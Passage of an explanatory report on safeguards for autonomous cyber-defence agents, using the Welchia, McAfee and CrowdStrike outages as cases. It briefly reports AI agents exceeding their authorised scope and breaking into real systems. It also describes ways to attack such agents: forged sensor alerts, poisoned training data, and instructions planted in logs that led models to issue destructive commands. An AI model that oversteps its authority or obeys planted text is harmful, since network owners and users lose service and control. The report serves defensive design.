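The fourth step matters because the enemy may cut the link straight after the handover, leaving the machines with no defender. The time limit has to be long enough that control doesn't pass back and forth whenever the signal drops briefly. The last step prevents the agent from treating the centre's repairs as the work of an intruder.

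### The 2022 NATO experiment

One experiment, at NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in November 2022, tried to measure whether an agent of this kind makes human defenders more effective.

Argonne National Laboratory reports that the six teams worked remotely from various countries and didn't know the scenario or the networks beforehand. Besides looking after its simulated power grid, each team had to set up a list of services, respond to requests from the organisers and try to stop the other teams from doing the same. If a team's power went down for more than ten minutes, critical systems could go offline.

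Blakely and colleagues gave the prototype to three of the teams, chosen at random. It mapped the network and advised its users. Argonne, which built it, says it helped the teams understand the attacks and the attackers.

Whether it made them better defenders is much less clear. All six grids stayed online, which leaves total system uptime and the teams' own reports as evidence. The abstract by Blakely and colleagues mentions no gain on either.

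Even a clear lead would have been hard to interpret. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six teams get the prototype, so a useless prototype would have had a one-in-20 chance of going to the three best teams. The teams also affected one another's results, because each was attacking the rest. A team might have stayed online longer because its opponents were weak, or because the prototype gave it more time to attack them. The teams also knew whether they had the prototype, which could have influenced their reports.

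A more informative experiment would repeat the same attacks against more teams and measure how long each took to respond correctly and how many healthy systems it disrupted. To test Kott's argument, the experiment would need to let some teams interrupt an agent that acts by itself, while others could only change its goals.

### How agents find one another and agree

One supervisor can't follow hundreds of agents. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Ant-Based Cyber Defense* arranges the agents in a hierarchy under human supervisors. A "Sergeant" agent controls each section of the network, a "Sentinel" runs on each monitored machine, and small mobile "Sensors" swarm through the network looking for malicious activity and faulty settings. The supervisors need to understand only what the Sergeants report, provided the Sergeants pass on what matters.

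Agents also have to deal with one another directly. In the architecture report by Kott and colleagues, Edlira Dushku and Luigi Mancini write that each agent must be able to handle a problem alone and cooperates only to extend what it can do.

**Discovery** lets an agent find friendly agents nearby. Agents under attack may need to use a hidden, encrypted channel, and an agent in serious danger can make itself undiscoverable. This hides it from malware searching for defenders, but also from friendly agents that could help.

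**Authentication** confirms that an agent is who it claims to be. The agents share a naming scheme and receive secret keys before the mission. This should prevent a Sybil attack, in which one intruder poses as many agents and outvotes the real ones. Authentication can't show that a genuine agent is still healthy. Once authenticated, the agents tell each other what services they offer and how much memory, storage and processing power they have.

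**Negotiation** begins when a plan needs more resources than one agent has, or affects a plan that several agents share. The agent sends a request to other agents that seem able to help, and each can accept, reject or propose something else. If the agents agree, they record the terms and update their plans.

Suppose the agent on one vehicle finds that a map-sharing service is behaving maliciously and that a second vehicle runs the same service. It warns the second vehicle's agent. The second agent can stop the service at once and revise its own plan, finish what it is doing first, agree on condition that the first agent takes over one of its tasks, or ignore the warning. Dushku and Mancini don't say who would decide what happens if the first agent considered it reckless to ignore the warning.

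Under the architecture, agents would share only what a task requires, because an attacker who took over one agent could otherwise learn every agent's secrets. But an agent that receives only a brief warning has little evidence to check it against. The architecture leaves the details of negotiation, and how agents come to trust one another on a battlefield, to later work.

### When every gateway slows down

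Agents can fail as a group even if each one behaves sensibly. Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner give an example in the workshop report by Kott and colleagues. Suppose each gateway (a device that passes traffic from one network to another) has an agent that has learned to slow the gateway down when one source suddenly sends much more traffic than usual. This is a reasonable response to an attacker trying to flood the network. But legitimate traffic also surges in an emergency, so all the gateways slow down just when people need them most.

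Some invented numbers show how the effect builds up. A command post normally sends 100 messages a minute through three gateways in a row. Each gateway halves the traffic from any source that is sending at least twice its usual amount. The base comes under fire, and the command post starts sending 800 messages a minute:

| Gateway | Messages arriving per minute | Messages passed on per minute |
|---|---|---|
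| First | 800 | 400 |
| Second | 400 | 200 |
| Third | 200 | 100 |

Only 100 messages a minute get through, the same as on a quiet day, and the other 700 are delayed or lost. If the sender's software resends messages that get no reply, the surge grows and looks even more like an attack.

Each gateway has halved the traffic, as its designers intended, so a test of any one of them would reveal no fault. If the 800 messages had come from an attacker, the result would have been excellent. To tell the two cases apart, the agents would need to know that the base was under fire.

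Blowers, Harney and Wehner suggest giving agents different decision rules, because people also judge situations differently and so don't all make the same mistake. This works best where traffic can take several routes, since one gateway that rarely slows traffic can keep a route open. It helps less when the gateways are in a row. If one of the three never slowed anything, the other two would still cut 800 messages to 200. For gateways in a row, it would be better to agree beforehand that only the first may slow a given source, which would let 400 through, or to reserve capacity for the command post.

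Containment can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a vehicle has a main radio and a backup, each with its own agent. Both agents respond to a false alarm by shutting down their own radios, each expecting the crew to use the other one, and the crew is left with no radio. A short negotiation would prevent this if each agent had to reserve the other radio before shutting down its own. If the agents can't reach each other, they need a default that the designers chose in advance, such as always leaving the backup on.

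Blowers, Harney and Wehner imagine a group of robots guarding a resource. When an intruder probes them, the robots can ignore the probe to keep their position secret, respond with minimal force or respond with full force. Software agents face a similar choice when someone scans their network. If nine of ten agents stay hidden but the tenth blocks the scan, the intruder learns that the network is defended. The three authors therefore want whole groups of agents to be tested in realistic conditions, including under stress. Groups that organise themselves well when resources are plentiful can fail catastrophically when resources run short.

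## How can designers keep it from destructive actions?

Automated defence caused large outages long before anyone tried to build an agent that plans or learns. In accidents in 2003, 2010 and 2024, defensive mistakes spread quickly even though some of the obvious safeguards were already in place.

### Three accidents

In August 2003, while a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows, a second worm, Welchia, got into computers through the same flaw and tried to remove Blaster. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that Welchia then downloaded and installed Microsoft's fix. One computer can download the fix without trouble, but on large networks so many did so at once that the traffic brought the network down. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services nearly stopped for 50,000 PCs on the Navy Marine Corps Intranet.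 The Department of Veterans Affairs couldn't handle the load either, according to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003).

In April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a faulty update to its malware signatures. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government notice, warned that on one version of Windows XP the software was mistaking a legitimate system file, svchost.exe, for malware. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, describes computers that restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. McAfee's central distribution tool seems to have spread the bad update faster, but it couldn't deliver the fix because the affected computers were offline, so somebody usually had to go to each machine. Some readers told Bruneau of networks with thousands of computers down.

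On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon security software an update that crashed Windows. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million. The update was live for 78 minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so it affected more than 100,000 devices a minute on average. Banks, hospitals and retailers were among the organisations it disrupted (Fortune, 2024). The update's purpose was to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It wasn't supposed to block or delete anything. Even collecting data, normally the mildest thing a defender can do, can therefore stop machines completely.

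None of these was a learning agent. Falcon contains AI models, but CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that the faulty update consisted of detection rules separate from them. Welchia shows that an action harmless on one machine can do damage when thousands of machines take it together. McAfee's mistake also destroyed the easiest means of repair. CrowdStrike withdrew its update fairly quickly, but that did not fix the machines that had already crashed.

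A more intelligent agent might have avoided some of this, for instance by recognising that the file it was about to quarantine was part of Windows. But it could also do things its designers never foresaw. In 2026, AI agents in cyber tests at OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their authorised scope and broke into real organisations' systems.

In his 2018 article, Kott distinguishes his agent from "good viruses" such as Welchia. He says that it copies itself only under explicit conditions and only between authorised, cooperating computers, and that it is for military use, where most of the concerns about good viruses don't apply. His point about authorisation is fair, since Welchia spread without permission. His point about military use is weaker, because one of the networks Welchia clogged belonged to the US Navy, and permission would not have reduced the traffic.

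### Reach and impact

In the workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner judge an agent's risk by its reach and its impact. For an autonomous weapon, reach is its range and impact is the damage it can do. They argue that reach should never exceed what the mission needs, and that designers should weigh that need against the harm the agent might cause.

Their first example is an agent that runs a remote device with no network connection. The agent's impact depends on whether the device is a weapon, a communications relay or a radar station, and on whether misuse or neglect of the device's parts could be dangerous. The device's isolation seems to limit the agent's reach but may not contain it completely. They cite Stuxnet, a worm built for one specific target that escaped into the outside world. An agent on a network is harder to assess because its reach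 may extend to every device there and to connected networks.

CrowdStrike's accident did moderate harm to each machine but affected a very large number of them. By contrast, an agent in one armoured vehicle may be able to affect only that vehicle, but it could disable the steering while the vehicle was moving fast.

The NATO group's rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on its own computer limits the damage one agent can do. It would not have prevented the McAfee accident, because each copy of the software quarantined a file only on its own computer. Designers therefore also have to consider how many computers a shared flaw could affect. If 500 vehicles carry identical agents, each agent can disable only its own vehicle, but if one agent mistakes a routine software update for malware, all 500 will make the same mistake.

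### Restrict the agent or give it rules?

Blowers, Harney and Wehner describe two ways to reduce the risk of destructive actions. Restriction, or bounded autonomy, limits what the agent can do, whatever it decides. Self-guidance gives the agent a code of behaviour to apply to its decisions.

They treat restriction as the first design decision, but report that researchers disagree about when to impose it. Some want boundaries built in. Others would leave learning unconstrained until the agent has trained enough in simulation, because it may find good solutions that no person would have thought to allow. These positions are fairly easy to reconcile, since an agent can explore freely in a simulator and still face strict limits on a real network.

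Self-guidance depends on the agent knowing what is going on. Blowers, Harney and Wehner imagine an agent that follows the Geneva Convention but whose sensors can no longer identify people because of a malfunction or sabotage. A cyber-defence agent with a rule against interrupting patient care would have a similar problem if it didn't know which servers patient care depends on. The rules might also become corrupted. The three also suggest storing them separately, so that any change makes the agent destroy itself and perhaps the device. That seems too drastic for most networks, because one damaged file could then remove the only defender.

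Restrictions also need accurate information, such as a list of critical servers. But people can check the list before deployment, and the program that enforces it doesn't have to interpret anything during an attack. Most practical safeguards are therefore restrictions.

### Allowed actions and protected machines

An allowed-action list works best when enforced by a separate program between the agent and the machines it defends. The agent sends requests to this program, which carries out only those on the list, such as "block this address" or "isolate an office laptop for up to 15 minutes". It refuses everything else, including actions the designers never thought of, which a list of forbidden actions would let through.

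However, the program can't detect when an allowed action is a mistake. A list for McAfee's software would have had to allow it to quarantine files, because customers had bought it for that purpose. The list's entries also have to be specific. COHORT's language-model agents write their own firewall commands, so a list that allowed them to change any firewall rule would let them block all traffic. The program would need to check the address, direction and duration of each rule, which becomes harder as the agents' commands become more varied.

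Designers can also write a second list, of machines and files that the agent may not touch, or may touch only with approval. If McAfee's software had refused to remove Windows' own files, the bad update would have caused many false alarms but probably no outage. During the incident, one of Bruneau's readers tried something similar. He or she told the software not to scan svchost.exe, and asked whether this would work. It might well have kept the computers running, but the software would also have missed any malware that replaced the file. It would be safer to keep scanning the file but forbid the software to remove it as long as it matches Microsoft's approved copy.

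An agent can disrupt a protected machine by acting on another machine it depends on. It might leave a hospital's records server alone but isolate the login server, which would stop doctors from opening records. To prevent this, the list of protected machines has to include everything the records server needs, and many organisations couldn't produce such a list. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article, argues that an organisation without a clear view of its own systems can't safely automate decisions about them.

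Physical separation, which Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar suggest for weapons, gives stronger protection. The weapons run on separate hardware controlled by a person or conventional software, so even an agent that had gone completely wrong could not fire them. The same design could keep an agent away from a car's brakes. But it prevents only direct control. Weapons on separate hardware may still need data from a computer that the agent can switch off, and in one of the NATO group's examples, shutting down a radio may make a weapon system malfunction. The agent also can't defend weapons it can't reach, so they need some other protection from malware.

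### Caps on speed and scale

Blowers, Harney and Wehner mention limits on an agent's resources and on its access to the network. A simple version is a cap on the number of disruptive actions per hour. The cap can't prevent an individual mistake, but it does limit how many machines are down at the same time:

machines down at once ≤ actions allowed per hour × hours needed to restore each one

If the agent may isolate five machines an hour and staff restore each one within four hours, no more than 20 will be down at once. The traffic detector in the earlier example flagged about 110 machines, 100 of them healthy. An agent without a cap could isolate them all within minutes, but this one would have to stop at five, and staff would have the rest of the hour to notice that something was wrong.

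The same cap is dangerous in a fast attack. If an infection begins on one machine and doubles every ten minutes, it reaches 64 machines within an hour. An agent that missed the first few infections would have little chance of stopping the attack with five isolations.

Caps also have to cover all the agents together. McAfee's software disabled thousands of computers with only one action on each, so an hourly cap on each copy would not have prevented this. A shared cap requires a coordinator that every agent can contact. Agents that may lose contact need an allowance in advance, perhaps two isolations each, and designers should then assume that a shared flaw could make them all use their full allowances at once.

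For updates, a staged rollout serves a similar purpose. CrowdStrike now sends new detection rules to a test group first and then to successively larger groups. Between stages, it waits and checks for crashes, performance problems or a jump in false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules. In 2010, one of Bruneau's readers was already sending McAfee's updates to a group of computers before the rest of the organisation, and was happy with the arrangement.

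An agent could stage its own actions in the same way. If it finds a suspicious file on 4,000 laptops, it could quarantine the file on one of them and check that the laptop still works before moving to the others. This would catch a mistake like McAfee's, but it might not catch one like Welchia's, which did harm only when many computers acted together. It might also miss faults that appear only under particular conditions. The flaw behind CrowdStrike's crash had been in the software since February 2024, and several earlier rule updates had caused no trouble.

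### Reversible steps and automatic rollback

When several actions would work, the agent can try a reversible one first, such as quarantining a file before deleting it. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explains that McAfee's software had quarantined svchost.exe, and that users could restore the file after installing a correction. But many of the computers were restarting endlessly with no network connection. One person who commented on Bruneau's post expected to have to visit 1,000 computers with a USB stick.

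An action is therefore only as reversible as the remaining equipment allows. Automatic rollback reduces this problem by undoing the action unless a check shows that it was safe:

1. The agent saves the machine's settings and a copy of any file it is about to change.
2. A separate program on the same machine starts a timer, set to ten minutes for example.
3. The agent carries out the action.
4. The separate program checks whether the machine can still do its essential work, such as reaching the login server.
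5. If the check fails, or the timer runs out before the check has succeeded, the program restores the saved state.

The timer runs on the machine itself, so rollback works even if the action has cut off the network. Rollback might have restored many of the computers that McAfee's update disabled, provided the rollback program didn't depend on svchost.exe. It would have been less reliable against the 2024 crash, because CrowdStrike's software loads very early when Windows starts, possibly before an ordinary rollback program could run. The rollback program would have to start before CrowdStrike's software.

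If the agent was right about the attack, rolling back its actions helps the intruder. Restoring the old files may bring back the malware, and removing a block reopens the intruder's connection. One compromise is to loosen the restrictions instead of removing them all. For example, the machine could reach the login server again, but not unfamiliar internet addresses.

### Review and voting

CrowdStrike's update had passed an automated review by the Content Validator, a program that checks new detection rules before release. Another program, the Content Interpreter, applies the rules on customers' machines by comparing each one with data about recent activity. The validator was written to expect that the interpreter would receive 21 pieces of data, the number in the definition file, but the interpreter received only 20.

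For months this made no difference, because every rule accepted anything in the 21st position, so the interpreter never tried to read it. On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value there. The validator approved the rule, and Windows crashed when the interpreter tried to read a value that didn't exist.

The validator had relied on the same wrong number as the people who wrote the rule. An agent's reviewer might fail in the same way if it shared the planner's world model. A reviewer is more useful when it has a different source of information, such as a trial of the action on a copy of the machine. CrowdStrike says it now tests every new set of matching criteria, whereas previously it could rely on a test of the first set of each type.

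Voting is a form of review in which several agents check one another. Thomas and Drašar suggest three different implementations that decide the next action by majority. Suppose each agent would wrongly isolate 5 per cent of healthy machines and fail to isolate 10 per cent of compromised ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two of them want to isolate a healthy machine is

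3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7 per cent. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Who has to agree | Healthy machines isolated | Compromised machines missed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |

A majority vote reduces both kinds of mistake. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false isolations but leaves more than a quarter of the compromised machines connected.

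As with the two sensors in the earlier example, these figures assume that the agents make mistakes independently. If a routine software update makes 3 per cent of healthy machines look infected to all three agents, no voting rule can bring false isolations below 3 per cent. Agents from three companies may still make the same mistakes if they use the same sensor or learned from the same public data.

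### Stop controls and fail-safe states

Blowers, Harney and Wehner also list ways for people to supervise an agent from outside, including manual overrides and "input dependencies", which make the agent's actions depend on input from a person.

These controls behave differently when communications fail. With a manual override, the agent continues until it receives a stop order, so a faulty agent that has lost its link can't be stopped remotely. With an input dependency, the agent might be allowed to act only if it has received a signed permission within the last five minutes, so losing the link disables a healthy agent as well as a faulty one. That may be acceptable in an office with a reliable network and a person on call, but on a drone whose link is jammed, it would remove the defender just when nobody else could help. Designers could let the loss of permission remove only the agent's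 destructive powers, so that it could still scan, deploy decoys and block connections briefly.

In either case, the control should act on something outside the agent, such as the account whose permissions the agent uses, because a faulty agent may not respond to a request to stop. The control should normally block new plans but let the agent finish or undo its current step, to avoid leaving a repair half finished.

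People may be slow to use the control. CrowdStrike's staff needed 78 minutes to identify the problem and withdraw the update. A program that watched for computers suddenly going offline might have stopped the distribution within a few minutes. It would sometimes stop a good update, because a real attack can also take many computers offline.

Designers choose the fail-safe state in advance for each mission. It takes over when the other safeguards have rejected every option, or when a monitor finds that the agent itself is faulty. Designers can also build small fail-safes into individual components. After the crash, CrowdStrike added a check that keeps the interpreter from reading past the end of its data. A rule with the same fault should now fail without crashing Windows. The machine may then miss one kind of attack, but that is much less harmful than losing the whole machine.

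### Training an agent to be careful

Designers can also use training to make harmful actions less likely. If they do this by adding penalties to the reward, they have to decide how many points each kind of harm is worth, and AGENTX's reward showed how easily such choices go wrong. Constrained training keeps harm separate from the reward. The training program looks for a policy that will

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

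Here the cost is the harm the agent does to legitimate users in one run, and *d* is the highest average cost the designers will accept. If they measure cost in hours of lost service, they can set *d* to 10 hours without deciding how many hours of service a compromised server is worth.

A common way to do this is to train the agent on

reward − λ × cost

where λ is a weight that the training program adjusts as it goes. If the average cost over a batch of runs is above *d*, the program raises λ, which makes harmful actions less attractive. If the average is below *d*, the program lowers λ. In effect, the program works out the size of the penalty by itself.

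The weakness is that the limit applies to an average. Suppose *d* is 10 hours of lost service per run, and two agents each complete 1,000 runs. Agent A causes five hours of lost service in every run. Agent B causes none in 999 runs, but in the other one it shuts down a hospital's network, causing 5,000 hours of lost service. Both agents average five hours per run, so both meet the limit.

| | Average cost over all 1,000 runs | Average cost over the worst 1% (10 runs) |
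|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 5 |
| Agent B | 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 5 | 5,000 ÷ 10 = 500 |

Both agents meet the limit of 10, but a hospital would not consider them equally safe. The difference shows up in the average over only the worst runs, which is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Training an agent to keep CVaR low is one form of risk-averse training. Bates and colleagues use CVaR to assess cyber-defence agents after training, based on their worst 5 per cent of episodes. They note that other researchers in safe reinforcement learning have used it as a constraint during training, but they leave that use in cyber defence to future work. Training with CVaR is therefore promising for cyber defence, but there is little evidence yet of how much it would help.

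One weakness of CVaR is that the result depends on how many runs count as the worst. Agent B's average is 500 over the worst 1 per cent of runs but 100 over the worst 5 per cent, so it might pass a limit at 5 per cent that it would fail at 1 per cent. Another weakness is that rare disasters may be missing from the sample. If agent B has a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster in each run, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and agent B would then look perfect by either measure. With 5,000 runs, that chance falls below 1 per cent.

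A risk measure cannot include harms that the simulator leaves out. CAGE-2 does not simulate hospitals, so an agent trained in it would learn nothing about the harm it could do to them, even with a limit on how bad its worst runs could be.

### Limits that the agent can't unlearn

Training makes a harmful action unlikely, but a separate program can block it. Suppose a trained agent has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing a forbidden action at each decision. If it makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, it will choose that action about three times a day. The separate program would block the action every time, even in situations unlike anything in the agent's training, provided that the program's rules cover the action and the agent can't bypass them.

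AICA's design makes the second condition hard to meet, because the agent has the powers of a system administrator. An administrator can usually switch off other programs on the same computer, including one that enforces limits. It would be safer to run the agent under an ordinary account and give administrator powers only to the program that checks its requests, ideally on separate hardware. A language-model agent needs the same arrangement, because instructions to stay within certain bounds don't prevent it from issuing a command that exceeds them.

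However, an external limit is crude. A rule that forbids the agent to isolate the records server applies even when ransomware is about to reach the records and isolating the server is the only way to save them. A well-trained agent might recognise that exception.

The agent also has to learn the limits, or it may waste time on actions it can't take. An agent that receives no notice of a refusal, like the language-model defender in CAGE-4, could repeat the same request while the intruder spreads. Designers should train the agent with the limits in place and report each refusal to it as a percept. They should also record the refusals. If a program that normally refuses one request a week refuses 50 in a day, somebody should investigate, because either the agent has met something unfamiliar or its training was poor.

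### The cost of holding back

Each of these limits will sometimes block a necessary defensive action. For example, the Welchia worm harmed the US Navy partly because the Navy was cautious. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw a month earlier, but the Navy was still testing it because earlier patches had caused problems. It was about to install the patch when the worm arrived. "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you," Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the Navy's intranet programme, told Route Fifty. With hindsight, he would have installed the patch sooner. But careful testing before a wide release might have prevented the McAfee and CrowdStrike accidents.

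An owner might decide whether a limit is worth having by comparing the losses it prevents with the damage it allows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a burst of false alarms would lead an agent without a cap to isolate 100 healthy machines, at a cost of 20 each. A cap of five an hour would limit this to 20 machines before staff step in, saving 1,600 (80 × 20). In a fast attack, the same cap would let the intruder do an extra 40,000 of damage. The cap is worth having if bursts of false alarms are more than 25 times as common as fast attacks (40,000 ÷ 1,600).

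An office with one such burst a month and one fast attack every five years has 60 bursts for each attack, so it should keep the cap. A vehicle in combat may well face more attacks than bursts, in which case its crew would be better off without the cap. Owners will know these frequencies only roughly. On a vehicle, the extra damage may also include deaths, which is central to Kott's case for accepting the risk.

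His argument justifies a looser limit only if the agent is likely to use its freedom well. In the Swedish test, a strict cap would probably have improved the better-trained agent's defence against the Guided attacker, because most of the harm came from the agent's own actions.

Limits can also change with the circumstances. The cap might rise when a decoy and a file check both point to an intruder, or when a vehicle's crew declares an emergency. Computer Weekly recommends starting with a narrow range of actions and widening it as confidence in the agent grows. This is sensible for false alarms, because the owners can see over a few quiet months in an office how often the agent disturbs healthy machines. But they would learn almost nothing about how it would handle a capable intruder, so they would need to stage attacks before giving it wider powers.

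## Could an attacker turn the agent against the network it protects?

Yes, at least in principle, and the attacker may not have to break into the agent. The safeguards described so far deal mainly with mistakes the agent makes by itself, but an intruder can provoke the same mistakes on purpose and choose when they happen. Blowers, Harney and Wehner call this intentional compromise in the workshop report by Kott and colleagues. The intruder might forge the evidence the agent relies on, corrupt the data it learns from, plant misleading text where a language-model agent will read it, or seize the agent and use its privileges.

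### Forged evidence

In the earlier detection example, the traffic detector had already flagged a machine when an alert from the process sensor raised the agent's belief in a compromise from 9 to 64 per cent. An intruder who can set off the process sensor at will can therefore cause the same rise for any flagged machine. With the invented costs used earlier, the agent would then isolate the machine unless a person can answer within about 90 seconds.

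The traffic detector flags about 100 healthy machines, and the agent would normally isolate five of them. The intruder could make it isolate all 100. If the intruder also avoids setting off the process sensor on the machines it controls, the agent's estimated probability that those machines are compromised falls to about 1 per cent, so the agent leaves them connected.

The agent's arithmetic is correct, but the process sensor's 5 per cent false-alarm rate covers only accidental alarms. If designers allow for a one-in-ten chance that an intruder will set off the sensor on a healthy machine, the effective false-alarm rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5 per cent, and the agent's belief after two alerts is only 38 per cent. If forgery is certain, the second alert adds no evidence.

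An intruder might also trick agents into attacking one another. Blue-17 destroyed a friendly agent because a message in that agent's name carried an invalid signature. Anyone can send a message in another agent's name with an invalid signature, so an agent should discard such a message and draw no conclusion about the supposed sender.

The earlier cap of five isolations an hour would limit the damage to 20 healthy machines at a time, but the intruder could use it up with five forged alarms. The agent could then isolate nothing else for the rest of the hour, which may give the real attack enough time to spread. A higher cap would be harder to exhaust but would let the intruder cut off more healthy machines.

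It would be better to reserve part of the allowance for isolations confirmed by a decoy or a file check. If three of the five are reserved, forged process alerts can waste only two. The program that enforces the cap should also call a person when the allowance runs out, since that means either a serious attack or somebody imitating one.

### An attacker who practises

An intruder who knows how the agent reacts can also plan around it without forging anything. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) builds such an attacker from language models. One model summarises records of earlier attacks in a simulator, a second devises a strategy, and a third turns the strategy into a program that attacks a trained defender. The second model learns from the outcome, which serves as its reward. The researchers barred the attacker from reading the simulator's hidden state, so it had to work out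 which machines were decoys.

This attacker worsened the scores of four CAGE-4 defenders by an average of 628 per cent compared with the standard scripted attacker. A defender that used to lose 200 points would now lose about 1,460. In the Cyberwheel simulator, the defender lost more than 99 per cent of its reward. Such percentages can exaggerate the effect, because even a modest increase is a large percentage of a small initial penalty. Still, the weakness seems real, because a much simpler attacker that Rice and colleagues wrote by hand made the penalties of two CAGE-4 defenders about six times as large.

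Masukawa and colleagues tested new tactics, such as avoiding decoys, but didn't try to make the defenders attack their own network. Their attacker also needed a target to practise on and a score after every attempt. A real intruder might get both by capturing one vehicle and copying its agent, which is another drawback of giving a whole fleet the same frozen policy.

### Corrupted training data

A frozen policy protects against an intruder teaching the agent bad habits during a mission, but the intruder may have reached the training data beforehand. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) that an attacker can poison a network defender's training without direct access to its model, and while observing only part of the environment. They proposed countering this by applying the opposite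 of the change the attacker might make to the data. That presumably works best when the designers guess the attacker's method correctly.

An intruder can exploit even modest learning in the field. The agent on a ship at sea, in the earlier example, kept its policy fixed but updated its record of how often each sensor raises false alarms. Suppose an intruder repeatedly sets off the process sensor with harmless programs until the agent raises its estimate of the false-alarm rate from 5 to 50 per cent. An alert from that sensor now multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.50, or 1.8, instead of 18. Two alerts then give a belief of only 15 per cent, and with the earlier costs the agent would not isolate the machine even if nobody could ever answer. To prevent this, the agent could count only alarms that a person has investigated, and designers could limit how far the estimate may move between reviews.

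In the architecture report by Kott and colleagues, Dushku and Mancini warn that when agents learn from one another, an agent under an attacker's control could share information that leaves the others more vulnerable. They call for new methods of trusted learning but don't say what these would be.

### Instructions hidden in a log

Language models don't reliably distinguish text they should analyse from instructions they should follow. Prompt injection attacks exploit this weakness. Logs are a convenient route for these attacks because they record what outsiders send, including attempted usernames and requested web addresses. Someone with no account on the network can therefore put text in front of the agent.

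Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini acting as a security analyst. They generated artificial logs, planted text in those that recorded attacks, and asked the model to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested all 48 combinations of the three tasks, four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence, using 120 attack logs for each.

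Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless. When the model had no special protection, text that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority made it classify 68 per cent of attacks as harmless. Labelling each log field as untrusted data cut this to 15 per cent, but also restricting the model to a fixed set of answers raised it to 33 per cent.

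The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries. In that task, planted text that imitated the log's formatting succeeded 96 per cent of the time without defences, mostly by getting the model to leave out the attack or play it down. Software that checked only whether the model had called an attack harmless would have missed nearly all of these cases. Across all the tests, planted text succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time without defences and 11.8 per cent with the best defence.

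The model in these tests had no tools, so the planted text could hide an attack but couldn't make the model disable anything. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools for running commands on cloud systems and planted 32 instructions in logs and similar records, many of them disguised as repair procedures. Shah tested each model on each instruction five times. The test software intercepted the commands, so no harmful command took effect.

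| Model | Issued the planted command when told to investigate and fix problems | Issued it when told only to report | Issued a dangerous command on harmless records, when told to fix problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
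| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling a model to only report nearly eliminated the problem for every model except Llama, but an agent under that instruction can't contain an intruder. Recognising the planted text didn't always prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it in 72 per cent of trials and never issued the planted command, yet it issued other dangerous commands in 19 per cent. Based on the last column, some models appear unsafe with these tools even when nobody is attacking them.

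Microsoft's commercial filter caught only one of the 32 instructions planted in the logs and Google's caught none, although both detected the same instructions outside the logs.

Shah tested debugging assistants that had an unusually free choice of commands, and describes the results as an upper bound for more restricted agents. Newer models may also resist attacks better, but results don't carry over well between models, so it would be unwise to assume either way. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research, and it predicted a 92 per cent success rate for the blunt orders that never worked on the real model.

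### Seizing the agent

An intruder who takes over the agent can use its administrator's powers without having to fool it, and other machines may accept the agent's orders as genuine. Shah cites an incident in which an attacker hid a prompt in an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, telling the assistant to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts.

Dushku and Mancini would give each agent a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that records a fingerprint of the software as the computer starts. Another agent can compare this fingerprint with that of the approved software, a check known as remote attestation. But the chip records the fingerprint only at start-up, so the check won't detect an intruder who alters the agent later. They therefore want new ways to check software while it runs, and suggest that agents could also judge one another by their behaviour. Judging behaviour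 brings back the problem of forgery, since an intruder could make a healthy agent look suspicious.

An attacker could also target the agent's controllers. AICA's design lets a remote controller direct the agent and update its software, so anyone who took over the control node could command every agent it manages. Requiring two people to approve an update would make this harder.

### Making the agent harder to fool

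An intruder who controls a machine could tamper with two sensors running on it, even if those sensors never make the same mistake by accident. For the evidence to be independent of the intruder, at least one sensor has to be out of reach, for instance in a network switch or on separate hardware that checks files. Dushku and Mancini suggest that the command node compare reports from several sources, looking at the properties of the data as well as their values.

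Randomness makes the agent harder to predict. If it picks at random from four ways to confirm an alert, and the intruder can fake only one, a forged alert succeeds a quarter of the time. But over ten attempts the intruder has a 94 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.75¹⁰), so the agent also has to treat repeated failures to confirm an alert as a sign of tampering.

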